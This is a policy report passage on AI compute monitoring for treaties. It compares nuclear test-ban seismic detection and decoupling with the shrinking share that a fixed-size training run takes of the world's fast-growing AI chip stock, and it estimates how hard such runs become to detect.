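# Growing AI Compute and the Concealment of Fixed-Size Training Runs

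## Seismic monitoring and its nearly constant background

Compute monitoring is a proposed way to check how states and companies train artificial intelligence (AI). The largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, so a monitor who could track the chips could in principle tell whether somebody had trained a model above an agreed size. People who study the idea often draw on nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three families of nuclear treaty, including the bans on nuclear testing, which states check mainly with a network of some 300 remote sensor stations. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the same history to examine an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare every large use of computation for training.

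Monitoring a nuclear test ban and monitoring AI training both require picking out a prohibited event from a background of permitted or natural ones, but the seismic background is nearly constant while the AI background grows quickly. Seismologists work against small ground movements and daily earthquakes, which change little from year to year. An explosion of a given size stands out from the ground noise at least as well today as it did thirty years ago. A monitor of AI training would work against the legitimate use of the world's AI chips, whose total capacity multiplies by about 2.5 a year, so a training run of a given size takes up a smaller share of that capacity every year.

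A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Its size is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip. A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days occupies about 32,000 H100s if the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. Much of the world's stock of AI chips belongs to hyperscalers, which are companies with very large data-center fleets. In this report, the term refers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set by a law or an agreement, above which a run is subject to requirements or banned.

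### How a seismic station detects an explosion

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward and sends out a P-wave, the fastest seismic wave and the first to arrive. A seismometer records the ground motion as the wave passes, but ocean swell, wind, traffic and machinery also constantly shake the ground a little, and this can hide a weak P-wave. Analysts therefore divide the amplitude of the arriving wave by the amplitude of the ordinary ground motion at that station, and accept a detection only when this signal-to-noise ratio is high enough, commonly around three.

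Seismologists express the size of the source as a magnitude. For explosions they mostly use the body-wave magnitude, mb, which they calculate from the P-wave's amplitude after correcting for distance and depth. The scale is logarithmic: at the same distance, a source of magnitude 4 produces ground motion ten times as large as a source of magnitude 3. To turn a magnitude into an explosive yield they need a second formula, and National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the research arm of the US National Academies, gives one for small explosions in hard rock:

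mb = 4.45 + log10(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT. The constant 4.45 applies where rock carries P-waves well, as at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site. In Nevada the rock weakens the waves more, and the constant is 4.05. For larger tests the Council multiplied the logarithm by 0.75, because testers bury bigger devices deeper.

If the noise at a station halves, a wave half as large reaches the same signal-to-noise ratio. The smallest detectable magnitude therefore falls by the base-10 logarithm of two, about 0.3, and under the small-explosion formula the smallest detectable yield halves.

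Monitors cannot reduce the ground's background noise, but they can get a similar gain from arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres or more. A wave from a distant source reaches the instruments in a predictable order. Analysts shift each recording to correct for the delay and add the recordings together, which reinforces the signal and partly cancels the noise, since the noise differs from one instrument to the next. With N instruments, the noise falls relative to the signal by a factor of roughly the square root of N. An ideal array of 25 would cut it by a factor of five, lowering the detectable magnitude by 0.7. The array also shows the direction the wave came from.

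To locate an event, analysts normally want it recorded at three or more stations, so the detection limit at any place depends on the third-best-placed station. An extra station nearby can therefore lower the limit. At the time of the Council's map, 38 of the 50 stations in the main seismic network were sending data. The Council estimated that completing the network would lower the smallest detectable magnitude by 0.1 or 0.2 across Asia, the Indian Ocean and much of Africa. By the formula above, that would lower the smallest detectable yield by between a fifth and a little over a third.

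Stations within about 1,600 km of an event also record high frequencies, which fade over longer paths and help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward and produces strong P-waves, whereas an earthquake is a sideways slip that produces more S-waves, the slower shearing waves that arrive second. The Council found that recordings from these regional stations had improved sensitivity by as much as a factor of ten for many continental areas.

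### What the world network can detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), which uses seismic, underwater-sound, low-frequency-sound and radioactivity sensors. The IMS relies mainly on seismology to detect underground explosions. It had three certified stations in October 2000 and 264 in February 2011. CTBTO (2026) counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

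The Council's report gave the network's limits as the magnitude that it would detect with 90% probability at three or more stations. With only the primary seismic stations, as they stood in 2007, that magnitude was 3.8 for the whole world and 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa. More recently, *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability*, by Pennington and Price of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimated performance from earthquake records. They identified which events in a global catalogue each station had recorded or missed, then combined the results into a detection probability for every location. They found a 90% chance of detection at magnitude 4.0 and above in most of the world.

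| Assessment | Area | Magnitude at 90% detection | Yield, if the explosion is not muffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | Whole world | 3.8 | 220 to 560 tonnes |
| National Research Council | Asia, Europe, North Africa | 3.4 | 90 to 220 tonnes |
| Pennington and Price | Most of the world | 4.0 | about 350 to 900 tonnes (calculated here with the Council's formulas) |
| CTBTO | Worldwide | not stated | about 500 tonnes |

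The higher magnitude in the Livermore work is weak evidence of a decline since 2007. Pennington and Price called their estimate conservative because it relies on published readings, and analysts leave many readings out of the published bulletins. The official figure of 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (CTBTO, 2026), is within the range of the other estimates.

These figures are all for the global network. The Council put the limit near 20 tonnes where monitors have stations within regional distance and have studied the local rock, and near 5 tonnes at a known test site with instruments close by. *Monitoring Nuclear Testing is Getting Easier*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2017 Los Alamos review in reporting that the ability to detect a clandestine explosion had improved dramatically in two decades. Better instruments and analysis could produce this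 improvement because the seismic background did not grow along with them.

### Two backgrounds, and how constant they are

That last claim covers both ambient noise and earthquakes. A station can record a weak signal only if ambient noise is low enough. Earthquakes produce signals of their own, and the more there are, the more detections analysts must sort through before they can say that none was a bomb.

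Part of the ambient seismic noise is growing. Storm waves press on the sea floor and cause a continuous vibration called the microseism, which stations everywhere record. Aster's *How Global Warming Shakes the Earth* reports that at 73 stations, from 1988 to late 2024, its amplitude rose on average by 0.15% a year in the primary band, which comes from swell over shallow sea floor, and by 0.10% a year in the stronger secondary band, which comes from crossing waves. At the faster rate the noise grows by about 5.5% in 36 years. Most of this increase is outside the frequencies that matter for detecting explosions, because the microseism has periods of 4 to 20 seconds and monitors look for P-waves that vibrate about once a second or faster. Even if all of it fell within those frequencies, it would raise the smallest detectable magnitude by a little over 0.02. At 0.15% a year the noise would take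 more than 450 years to double, while AI computing capacity, growing 2.5-fold a year, doubles in about nine months.

The fast vibrations come largely from human activity. Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues (2020), in *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures*, found that lockdowns reduced high-frequency noise by up to 50% for months, the longest and most prominent quiet period of its kind on record. Poli, Boaga and colleagues (2020), in *The 2020 coronavirus lockdown and seismic monitoring of anthropic activities*, found the drop in northern Italy between 1 and 10 vibrations a second. *Effect of coronavirus lockdowns on the ambient seismic noise levels in Gujarat* reports that the drop in western India showed most clearly between 5 and 15 vibrations a second.

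These bands overlap with those used in regional monitoring, so the lockdown result is a fair test of the claim that the background is constant. A station whose noise halved could have detected an explosion of half the yield. But the effect was strongest at surface instruments in populated areas, and monitoring agencies prefer remote, quiet sites, so the gain for the IMS was presumably much smaller. The change was also temporary, but it shows that the human part of the noise follows human activity, and that a station will lose sensitivity if a city grows around it.

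Shorter disturbances matter more from day to day. Kvaerna (2009), of the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, pointed out that maps of average capability leave out the long tail of vibration after a large earthquake, which can significantly degrade the detection limit for a time. Unusual noise or the failure of a key station can also degrade it. *Near real-time monitoring of the IMS event detection capability* (Kværna, 2019) adds seasonal changes as another cause. An evader who was ready to fire could wait for such a moment, but could not choose when a large earthquake happens. The detection limit varies around its average and recovers after a disturbance.

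The Council counted an average of about 21 seismic events a day worldwide above magnitude 4.0, and about ten times as many for each one-unit drop in that threshold. (The US Geological Survey's scale gives earthquakes higher magnitudes, so it would put the count at about 35 a day.) Great earthquakes bring bursts of aftershocks, and some years are much busier than others. But the slow movement of the tectonic plates sets the long-run average, and that movement does not change noticeably in a human lifetime. Catalogues list more small earthquakes than they once did, mainly because more instruments now record them.

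By the Council's rule, a network that lowers its detection threshold from magnitude 4.0 to 3.4 has to deal with about 84 events a day instead of 21. For small explosions, a tenth of the yield means exactly one magnitude lower and ten times as many earthquakes. Seismologists have handled the extra events with computing power and better ways of separating earthquakes from explosions. They have had to do this only once for each improvement in sensitivity, because the number of earthquakes at a given magnitude stays about the same. However, the background from mining, which uses several million tons of chemical explosives a year, could grow with the economy.

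### Decoupling

An evader can also weaken the signal by decoupling, which means firing the device inside a large underground cavity. The blast spreads through empty space before it reaches the walls, so it sends much less energy into the rock as seismic waves. This lowers the explosion's seismic magnitude but doesn't change the noise at the stations or the number of earthquakes.

In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Landay, 2026) reported that the US official Christopher Yeaw described an explosion of magnitude 2.75, recorded at a station in Kazakhstan 720 km away, and said that China had used decoupling to conceal it. China denied any test. The Council's formula for Lop Nor converts magnitude 2.75 to about 20 tonnes for an explosion in direct contact with rock. NORSAR estimated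 3 to 15 tonnes, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Japan Institute of International Affairs, 2026). If the explosion took place in a large cavity, the true yield could have been hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (NPR, 2026). For a one-kiloton explosion, an apparent yield of 20 tonnes would be a 98% reduction.

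It remains unclear whether any explosion took place. NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the ratio of wave types fitted an explosion, but that the signal was weak, came from a single station and could still have had a natural cause. The CTBTO said that its system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, listed three remaining possibilities: a test hidden below the network's threshold, a test that the data centre in Vienna missed, or no test. Baker, writing three years before the accusation, found no known major failure of the monitoring system.

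In 2002 an earlier National Academies committee judged decoupling one of only two plausible ways to cheat, but hard to carry out and likely to fail at all but very low yields. A cavity test is also more likely to leak radioactive gases such as xenon, which other sensors can detect at the surface, because it doesn't heat and shock the surrounding rock the way an ordinary underground blast does. Monitors are also studying muffled blasts. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, described the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled nuclear explosion.

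The other method on the 2002 committee's list was mine masking, or setting off the device in a region where mines constantly fire large charges. The evader uses this legitimate activity as cover and does not alter the signal itself. Mine masking is the closer parallel for AI, since a hidden training run would sit among many lawful computations that look much like it.

### Three inspections or seven

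The amount of undetected cheating a treaty can tolerate has always been partly a political judgment. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspectors to visit the sites of doubtful tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, including how inspectors would work, but in Daley's account the two numbers summed up the dispute, and neither came from a seismologist. Each reflected how a government weighed doubt about cheating against foreign access, because an inspector who could confirm an earthquake could also spy.

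Either number would have allowed only a few visits a year, hardly enough to check every doubtful tremor in a country the size of the Soviet Union. The talks on a full ban failed. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Decoupling played a similar part in these arguments. It was a real technique with uncertain requirements. Daley, following the historian Nancy Gallagher, describes how opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that made it easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Both sides used technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone. The 1996 treaty allows inspections of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. Nobody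 could therefore use the provision to examine the 2020 events.

### Compute threshold and concealment limit

Treaties of this kind have a legal limit, which is easy to confuse with the concealment limit, the largest violation that a given monitoring system would probably miss.

The legal limit on nuclear tests can be above or below the concealment limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons. Distant stations could detect explosions far smaller than that, so the hard part was measuring their yield. By the Council's formulas for larger tests, an analyst who read a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan as if it had happened in Nevada would have estimated about 500 kilotons. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but the concealment limit is somewhere above zero, so there is a range of banned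 explosions that the network would probably miss.

The detection figures given earlier only approximate the top of that range, which also depends on the evader's methods. An explosion at the 90% level would escape detection only one time in ten, so the concealment limit for a test in direct contact with rock is lower than the table suggests. The limit may be much higher for a state that can dig a large enough cavity.

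The same two quantities apply to AI training. Daley asks how large an undeclared run a monitoring regime must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Negotiators can set a compute threshold without answering these questions. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and monitors would probably miss any undeclared run smaller than 10^27. A developer could then exceed the threshold several times over with a good chance of escaping notice. If the concealment limit were 10^25 instead, the monitors could lose some sensitivity before they began to miss banned runs. Negotiators can change the threshold by agreement, but the concealment limit depends on the monitors' tools, the evader's methods and the background, which for AI chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

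## How fast AI compute grows and how small a fixed run becomes

There is no public register of the world's AI chips. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue every quarter but only occasionally reports how many chips it sells, and Google does not disclose how many of its own chips it installs. The growth figure of 2.5x a year comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch also estimates how many chips the world had on a given date, and a training run's share is its size divided by that stock.

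### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips from each company. For Nvidia, it splits quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each part by an average price. If H100s brought in $20 billion in one quarter of 2024, at that year's estimated price of $25,000 to $32,000, Nvidia would have sold between 625,000 and 800,000 of them. Epoch AI uses the same method for AMD. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides by a TPU's production cost plus Broadcom's margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a company disclosure and the size of known data centers, and for Huawei, on outside analysts' counts.

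Nvidia has provided one good check on the method. Late in 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These estimates are fairly close, but a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, so the Blackwell undercount outweighs the Hopper overcount. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model undercounts Nvidia's shipments by about 0.9 million H100e, or about 5% of the total stock at the time.

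One H100e is the H100's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion a second. An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, and "dense" means that the rate excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak rate by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 comes to about 2.3 H100e, and the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, to 0.15. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate.

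Peak rates come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy for real performance. Memory and the links between chips also limit performance, especially when a chip runs a finished model for users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that accounts for these limits, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit arithmetic. A compute threshold counts arithmetic, so the 2.6-fold figure is more relevant to a training run.

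### How wide the error ranges are

Most of the published 90% intervals span a factor of about two, roughly 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Nvidia's are narrower. For the B300, a late Blackwell chip, Epoch AI estimated sales of 1.37 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, with a range of 1.16 to 1.61 million. Even for this one chip model in one quarter, the range is 450,000 H100e wide, 14 times the size of the reference run of 32,000 H100s.

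Adding up many chips and quarters cancels some of the error, as long as the individual errors are independent. But if the analysts have the average price of a whole generation wrong, every quarter of that generation is wrong in the same direction. They ran into this problem with the Hoppers. Huang's figures imply $25,000 a chip, but the analysts' split of Nvidia's revenue leaves $126 billion for Hoppers, which would buy 5 million chips at that price, a million more than Huang claimed. They settled on higher prices, which they justify partly by the servers and other equipment that Nvidia sells along with its chips.

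Amazon's Trainium chips are the weakest part of the estimate. They make up about 9% of all H100e sold up to the third quarter of 2025, by the January 2026 figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* bases this figure largely on two data centers that serve Anthropic, with 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them, and on a guess that these hold about half of all Trainium2s in use. Estimates for the last quarter of 2025 differ widely. The January table put Amazon's shipments at 388,000 H100e, whereas Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives 221,000.

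A second Epoch AI project tracks individual data centers, mostly from satellite images and public documents. The project's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's deployed AI capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. So the database probably misses more than half of the capacity implied by the sales data, and the interval is too wide for either project's data to serve as a close check on the other's.

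The estimates are still useful for working out a run's share of the stock. If the true stock were 1.5 times the central figure, the share would be a third smaller than estimated, which is less than the drop caused by six months of growth.

### Chips sold and chips operating

When it launched the sales data in January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. Nvidia's accounts then ran only to late October 2025, so most of the last quarter was missing. With that quarter filled in, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. (The number of physical chips sold by then happens to be about 20 million as well, because the weaker and stronger chips roughly average out to one H100 each.)

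Fewer chips were operating at the end of 2025 than had been sold. A chip counts as sold when Nvidia books the revenue, which may happen before the cloud company takes delivery. The chip must still reach a server maker, a data center and a working cluster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI therefore assumes a delay of one quarter and counts the chips sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e, as operating at the end of 2025. With a delay of two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

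The gap is this large because sales grow so fast. According to Voronoi's chart, the makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of all they had sold since the start of 2022. When the market grows 2.5-fold a year, a one-quarter delay between sale and use leaves about 20% of all chips ever sold not yet running. If the stock grew 10% a year, the same delay would leave little more than 2% not yet running.

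The estimates include chips that owners have since retired. Epoch AI puts a chip's working life at three to six years. Chips sold by the end of 2023 amount to about 1.6 million H100e, so even if all of them had been retired, the total at the end of 2025 would be only about 8% lower.

Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis of the largest data centers gives the latest operating total, 20.2 million H100e worldwide on 31 March 2026. That is almost exactly what had been sold three months earlier, and it probably rests on the same assumption about delay. It also fits the slower growth rate, since 16 million H100e would reach 20.1 million after one quarter at 2.5-fold a year and 21.6 million at 3.3-fold. But that difference is much smaller than the error in either total, so this one figure isn't enough to tell which rate is right.

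### A stock and its additions

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October it reported growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of years rather than a slowdown between January and October.

Both rates measure growth in the computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter. The January analysis described its result as growth in total capacity, but the analysts had fitted their trend to quarterly sales. Those sales include 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s and the capacity sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold. The October figure starts in 2024, so it excludes that rush.

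The January rate was probably a little too high for a second reason. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and late that year for Google, but only in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so the first appearance of those three looks like growth. Epoch AI judged the effect minimal because they made less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its own table, though, they account for about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024. If they had held a similar share in the two years before, the fitted rate would be near 3.0.

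The stock of AI compute is the sum of all additions so far, and it can grow at a different rate from the additions. The table below adds up the quarterly estimates, using Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025, and then assumes that additions grow 2.5-fold a year. The rows from 2026 on are extrapolations from that rate, not forecasts by Epoch AI.

| Year | Sold during the year (million H100e) | Growth in sales | Sold in total by year-end (million H100e) | Growth in total |
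|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | | 1.6 | |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1× | 6.9 | 4.4× |
| 2025 | 14.2 | 2.7× | 21 | 3.1× |
| 2026 (projected) | 35 | 2.5× | 56 | 2.7× |
| 2027 (projected) | 89 | 2.5× | 145 | 2.6× |
| 2028 (projected) | 221 | 2.5× | 367 | 2.5× |

The stock grew faster than sales in 2024 and 2025 because it was still small after the years before the boom. As long as sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth settles towards that rate. The November figure of 2.6-fold for capacity over the past year is about where this arithmetic puts the stock. (The jump in sales in 2024 is partly the newcomers again. Nvidia and Google alone sold 3.1 times as much as in 2023.)

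Epoch AI found some evidence that additions are slowing further, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet booked any revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Meanwhile, Google's supply has sped up. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100e, twice what Google received in the last quarter of 2025.

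The stock of AI compute would keep growing even if sales stopped growing. If chipmakers sold a constant 4.5 million H100e a quarter from the end of 2025, the operating stock would pass 70 million H100e by the end of 2028, more than four times its size three years earlier.

### The share of a fixed run

A run of a set size needs a certain number of chips for a certain time. A chip does useful work at its peak rate multiplied by its utilization, the fraction of the peak that it achieves in practice. Multiplying by the length of the run gives the work that one chip contributes, and dividing the size of the run by this gives the number of chips:

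n = F / (p × u × T)

F is the size of the run in FLOP, p the peak rate of one H100 in FLOP per second, u the utilization and T the duration in seconds. The run's share of a stock of N chips is n divided by N:

share = F / (N × p × u × T)

For the reference run, F is 10^26 FLOP. The H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, is close to 10^15 FLOP per second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI development, lists the chip's "total processing performance" as about 15,800. This measure is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, so dividing by 16 gives 988 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilization, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Over 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, one chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so the run needs about 32,000 chips.

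This is 0.2% of the 16 million H100e that were operating at the end of 2025. At the same 40% utilization, the whole stock would finish the run in about four hours, though nobody could spread a training run over every AI chip in the world.

If the stock grows by a constant factor g each year, it is N × g^t after t years. Nothing else in the formula changes, so a fixed run's share falls as 1/g^t. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the share falls by 60% in a year and to a tenth of its original value in about two and a half years. At 3.3-fold growth, it falls to a tenth in just under two years.

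The formula treats the stock as fixed during the run, but at 2.5-fold annual growth the stock rises by a quarter over 90 days. A run that starts with a 0.20% share therefore finishes with 0.16%.

The next table applies the formula to the reference run and to runs ten times smaller and larger, all lasting 90 days at 40% utilization. The largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, would fall between the last two sizes. All figures in the table are calculated. The stocks for 2023 and 2024 are the sums of quarterly sales estimates, delayed by one quarter, and those from 2026 on start from 16 million at the end of 2025.

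| End of year | Operating stock (H100e) | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^27 FLOP | Time for the whole stock to do 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 million | 0.32% | 3.2% | 32% | 2.9 days |
| 2024 | 5.0 million | 0.064% | 0.64% | 6.4% | 14 hours |
| 2025 | 16 million | 0.020% | 0.20% | 2.0% | 4.3 hours |
| 2026, at 2.5× a year | 40 million | 0.0080% | 0.080% | 0.80% | 1.7 hours |
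| 2026, at 3.3× a year | 53 million | 0.0061% | 0.061% | 0.61% | 1.3 hours |
| 2027, at 2.5× a year | 100 million | 0.0032% | 0.032% | 0.32% | 42 minutes |
| 2027, at 3.3× a year | 174 million | 0.0018% | 0.018% | 0.18% | 24 minutes |
| 2028, at 2.5× a year | 250 million | 0.0013% | 0.013% | 0.13% | 17 minutes |
| 2028, at 3.3× a year | 575 million | 0.0006% | 0.006% | 0.06% | 7 minutes |

The reference run's share of the world's chips fell by a factor of 16 in the two years to the end of 2025, faster than either projected rate. Part of this drop came from the boom in H100 sales, and part from makers whose chips enter the data only in 2024. Over the next three years, the share falls by a further factor of 16 at the slower rate and 36 at the faster one. At either rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2028 would use a smaller share of the world's chips than a run of 10^26 FLOP did at the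 end of 2025.

The lower rate probably slightly understates the stock for these years, because total capacity is still growing a little faster than sales. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and the stock accumulates them, about 300 million H100e would be operating at the end of 2028, a fifth more than in the table, and the reference run's share would be 0.011%. The higher rate is better treated as an upper bound.

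Limits on spending may hold growth below both rates. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow two- to threefold a year. The large cloud companies are raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends would make additions grow about 2.2-fold a year. If chips keep improving at that rate, spending would have to rise 1.9-fold every year for additions to grow 2.5-fold. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output, so it would have to reach about $3.7 trillion by 2028. For 3.3-fold growth, it would have to reach more than $6 trillion. These estimates are rough, since additions grew 2.7-fold in 2025 while spending rose 70%, but the faster rate would clearly require a much larger share of world output to go to AI.

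If capacity doubled each year, the stock would reach 128 million H100e at the end of 2028, and the reference run would take up 0.025% of it. That is twice the share in the 2.5-fold projection but an eighth of the share at the end of 2025. If annual additions stopped growing, the share would fall to about 0.05%. The run's share shrinks under all of these assumptions, though at different rates.

### Utilization, duration and number format

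Whoever plans a run chooses its length and number format and has some influence over utilization. Each changes the number of chips needed by as much as several months of growth in the stock, or more. The table shows the calculated effect on the reference run at the end of 2025.

| Version of the 10^26 FLOP run | H100s needed | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 40% utilization, 16-bit | 32,000 | 0.20% |
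| 30% utilization | 43,000 | 0.27% |
| 60% utilization | 21,000 | 0.13% |
| 30 days | 96,000 | 0.60% |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 0.10% |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 0.05% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 16,000 | 0.10% |
| 180 days, 60% utilization, 8-bit | 5,400 | 0.03% |

The 40 per cent utilization rate is a working assumption. A comment on the LessWrong post *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* uses the same figure to convert a cluster's 16-bit peak into the size of a training run. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and a developer with poor networking would achieve a lower rate. An evader who spread chips over several sites to avoid attention might therefore need more of them.

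The easiest way for a developer to use fewer chips is to train for longer. A run that takes a year instead of three months needs a quarter of the hardware. But the longer run delays the model, which matters because models fall behind within months, and it exposes the developer to the monitor's checks for longer.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that halving the number of bits used for each value roughly doubles a chip's computing speed. The H100's 8-bit peak is about twice its 16-bit peak, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about half as many H100s in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The saving isn't real if lower precision makes the training less effective, but Epoch AI reports that major AI developers now use 8-bit formats for training as well as for running models. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room for further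 reductions.

The number format changes how many H100s a run needs, but it barely changes the size of the total stock in H100e, because a chip that is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic is usually about 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit. The evader could also use newer chips than H100s. The reference run takes about 13,000 Blackwell chips, and the same run needs fewer chips with each new generation, although its size in H100e stays the same.

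Combining a long run, high utilization and 8-bit arithmetic reduces the requirement to 5,400 H100s, whereas a 30-day run at 30% utilization would need about 129,000. This 24-fold difference is about how much the stock of AI compute would grow in three and a half years at 2.5-fold a year. These choices affect the run's starting share of the stock but not how fast that share falls.

The run's share depends as much on which stock of compute it is measured against. The world total is the right denominator only for a monitor who has to search the whole world at once. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A tenth of the operating stock at the end of 2025 is 1.6 million H100e, and the reference run would take up 2% of that. A monitor who watched only China would face as much background compute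 as a global monitor did in early 2024. The run would take up an even larger share of a single company's compute, except in the largest fleets, since Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

### When a small share makes a run hard to detect

Whether a seismic station can detect an explosion depends almost entirely on the explosion's size relative to the ground noise, so the smallest detectable explosion grows in proportion to that noise. If the noise grew 2.5-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips does, the smallest detectable magnitude would rise by 0.4 every year.

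A cluster of 32,000 H100s draws the same power and needs the same building whether the rest of the world has 1 million chips or 250 million. A fall in the run's share of the world's compute makes it harder to find only if the monitor's error grows with the total.

Suppose a monitor looks for hidden chips by subtracting those it can account for from all those the world has made. A 1% error in its totals was 10,000 H100e at the end of 2023, less than a third of the reference run's 32,000, so the run's missing chips would have been noticeable. The same 1% was 160,000 H100e at the end of 2025, enough to hide five such runs. By the end of 2028, if the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it would be 2.5 million, enough to hide 78. For this kind of monitoring, the run's falling share of world compute is a fair measure of how much easier it has become to hide.

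The monitor's error might also grow more slowly than the total stock of chips. If its mistakes about individual chips were independent, some would cancel, and the error would grow only with the square root of the number of chips. If the stock grew a hundredfold, the error would grow tenfold. This is an optimistic case, because in practice whole shipments go missing and whole product lines are miscounted.

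A monitor might instead examine sites one by one. Its error then depends on what it can see at each site, and building another data center elsewhere doesn't change what it can see at a site with 32,000 chips. Growth adds sites to examine, but if the monitor has enough inspectors and images to cover them all, the run is no better hidden than before.

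## What compute thresholds hold fixed

The laws on advanced AI in California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the size of the reference run, so a run at the threshold takes up a shrinking share of the world's chips. A regulator might instead want to cover the largest models of the day, whose size keeps changing. Or it might want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, and the compute needed to train such a model falls as developers improve their methods.

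### Thresholds in force and proposed

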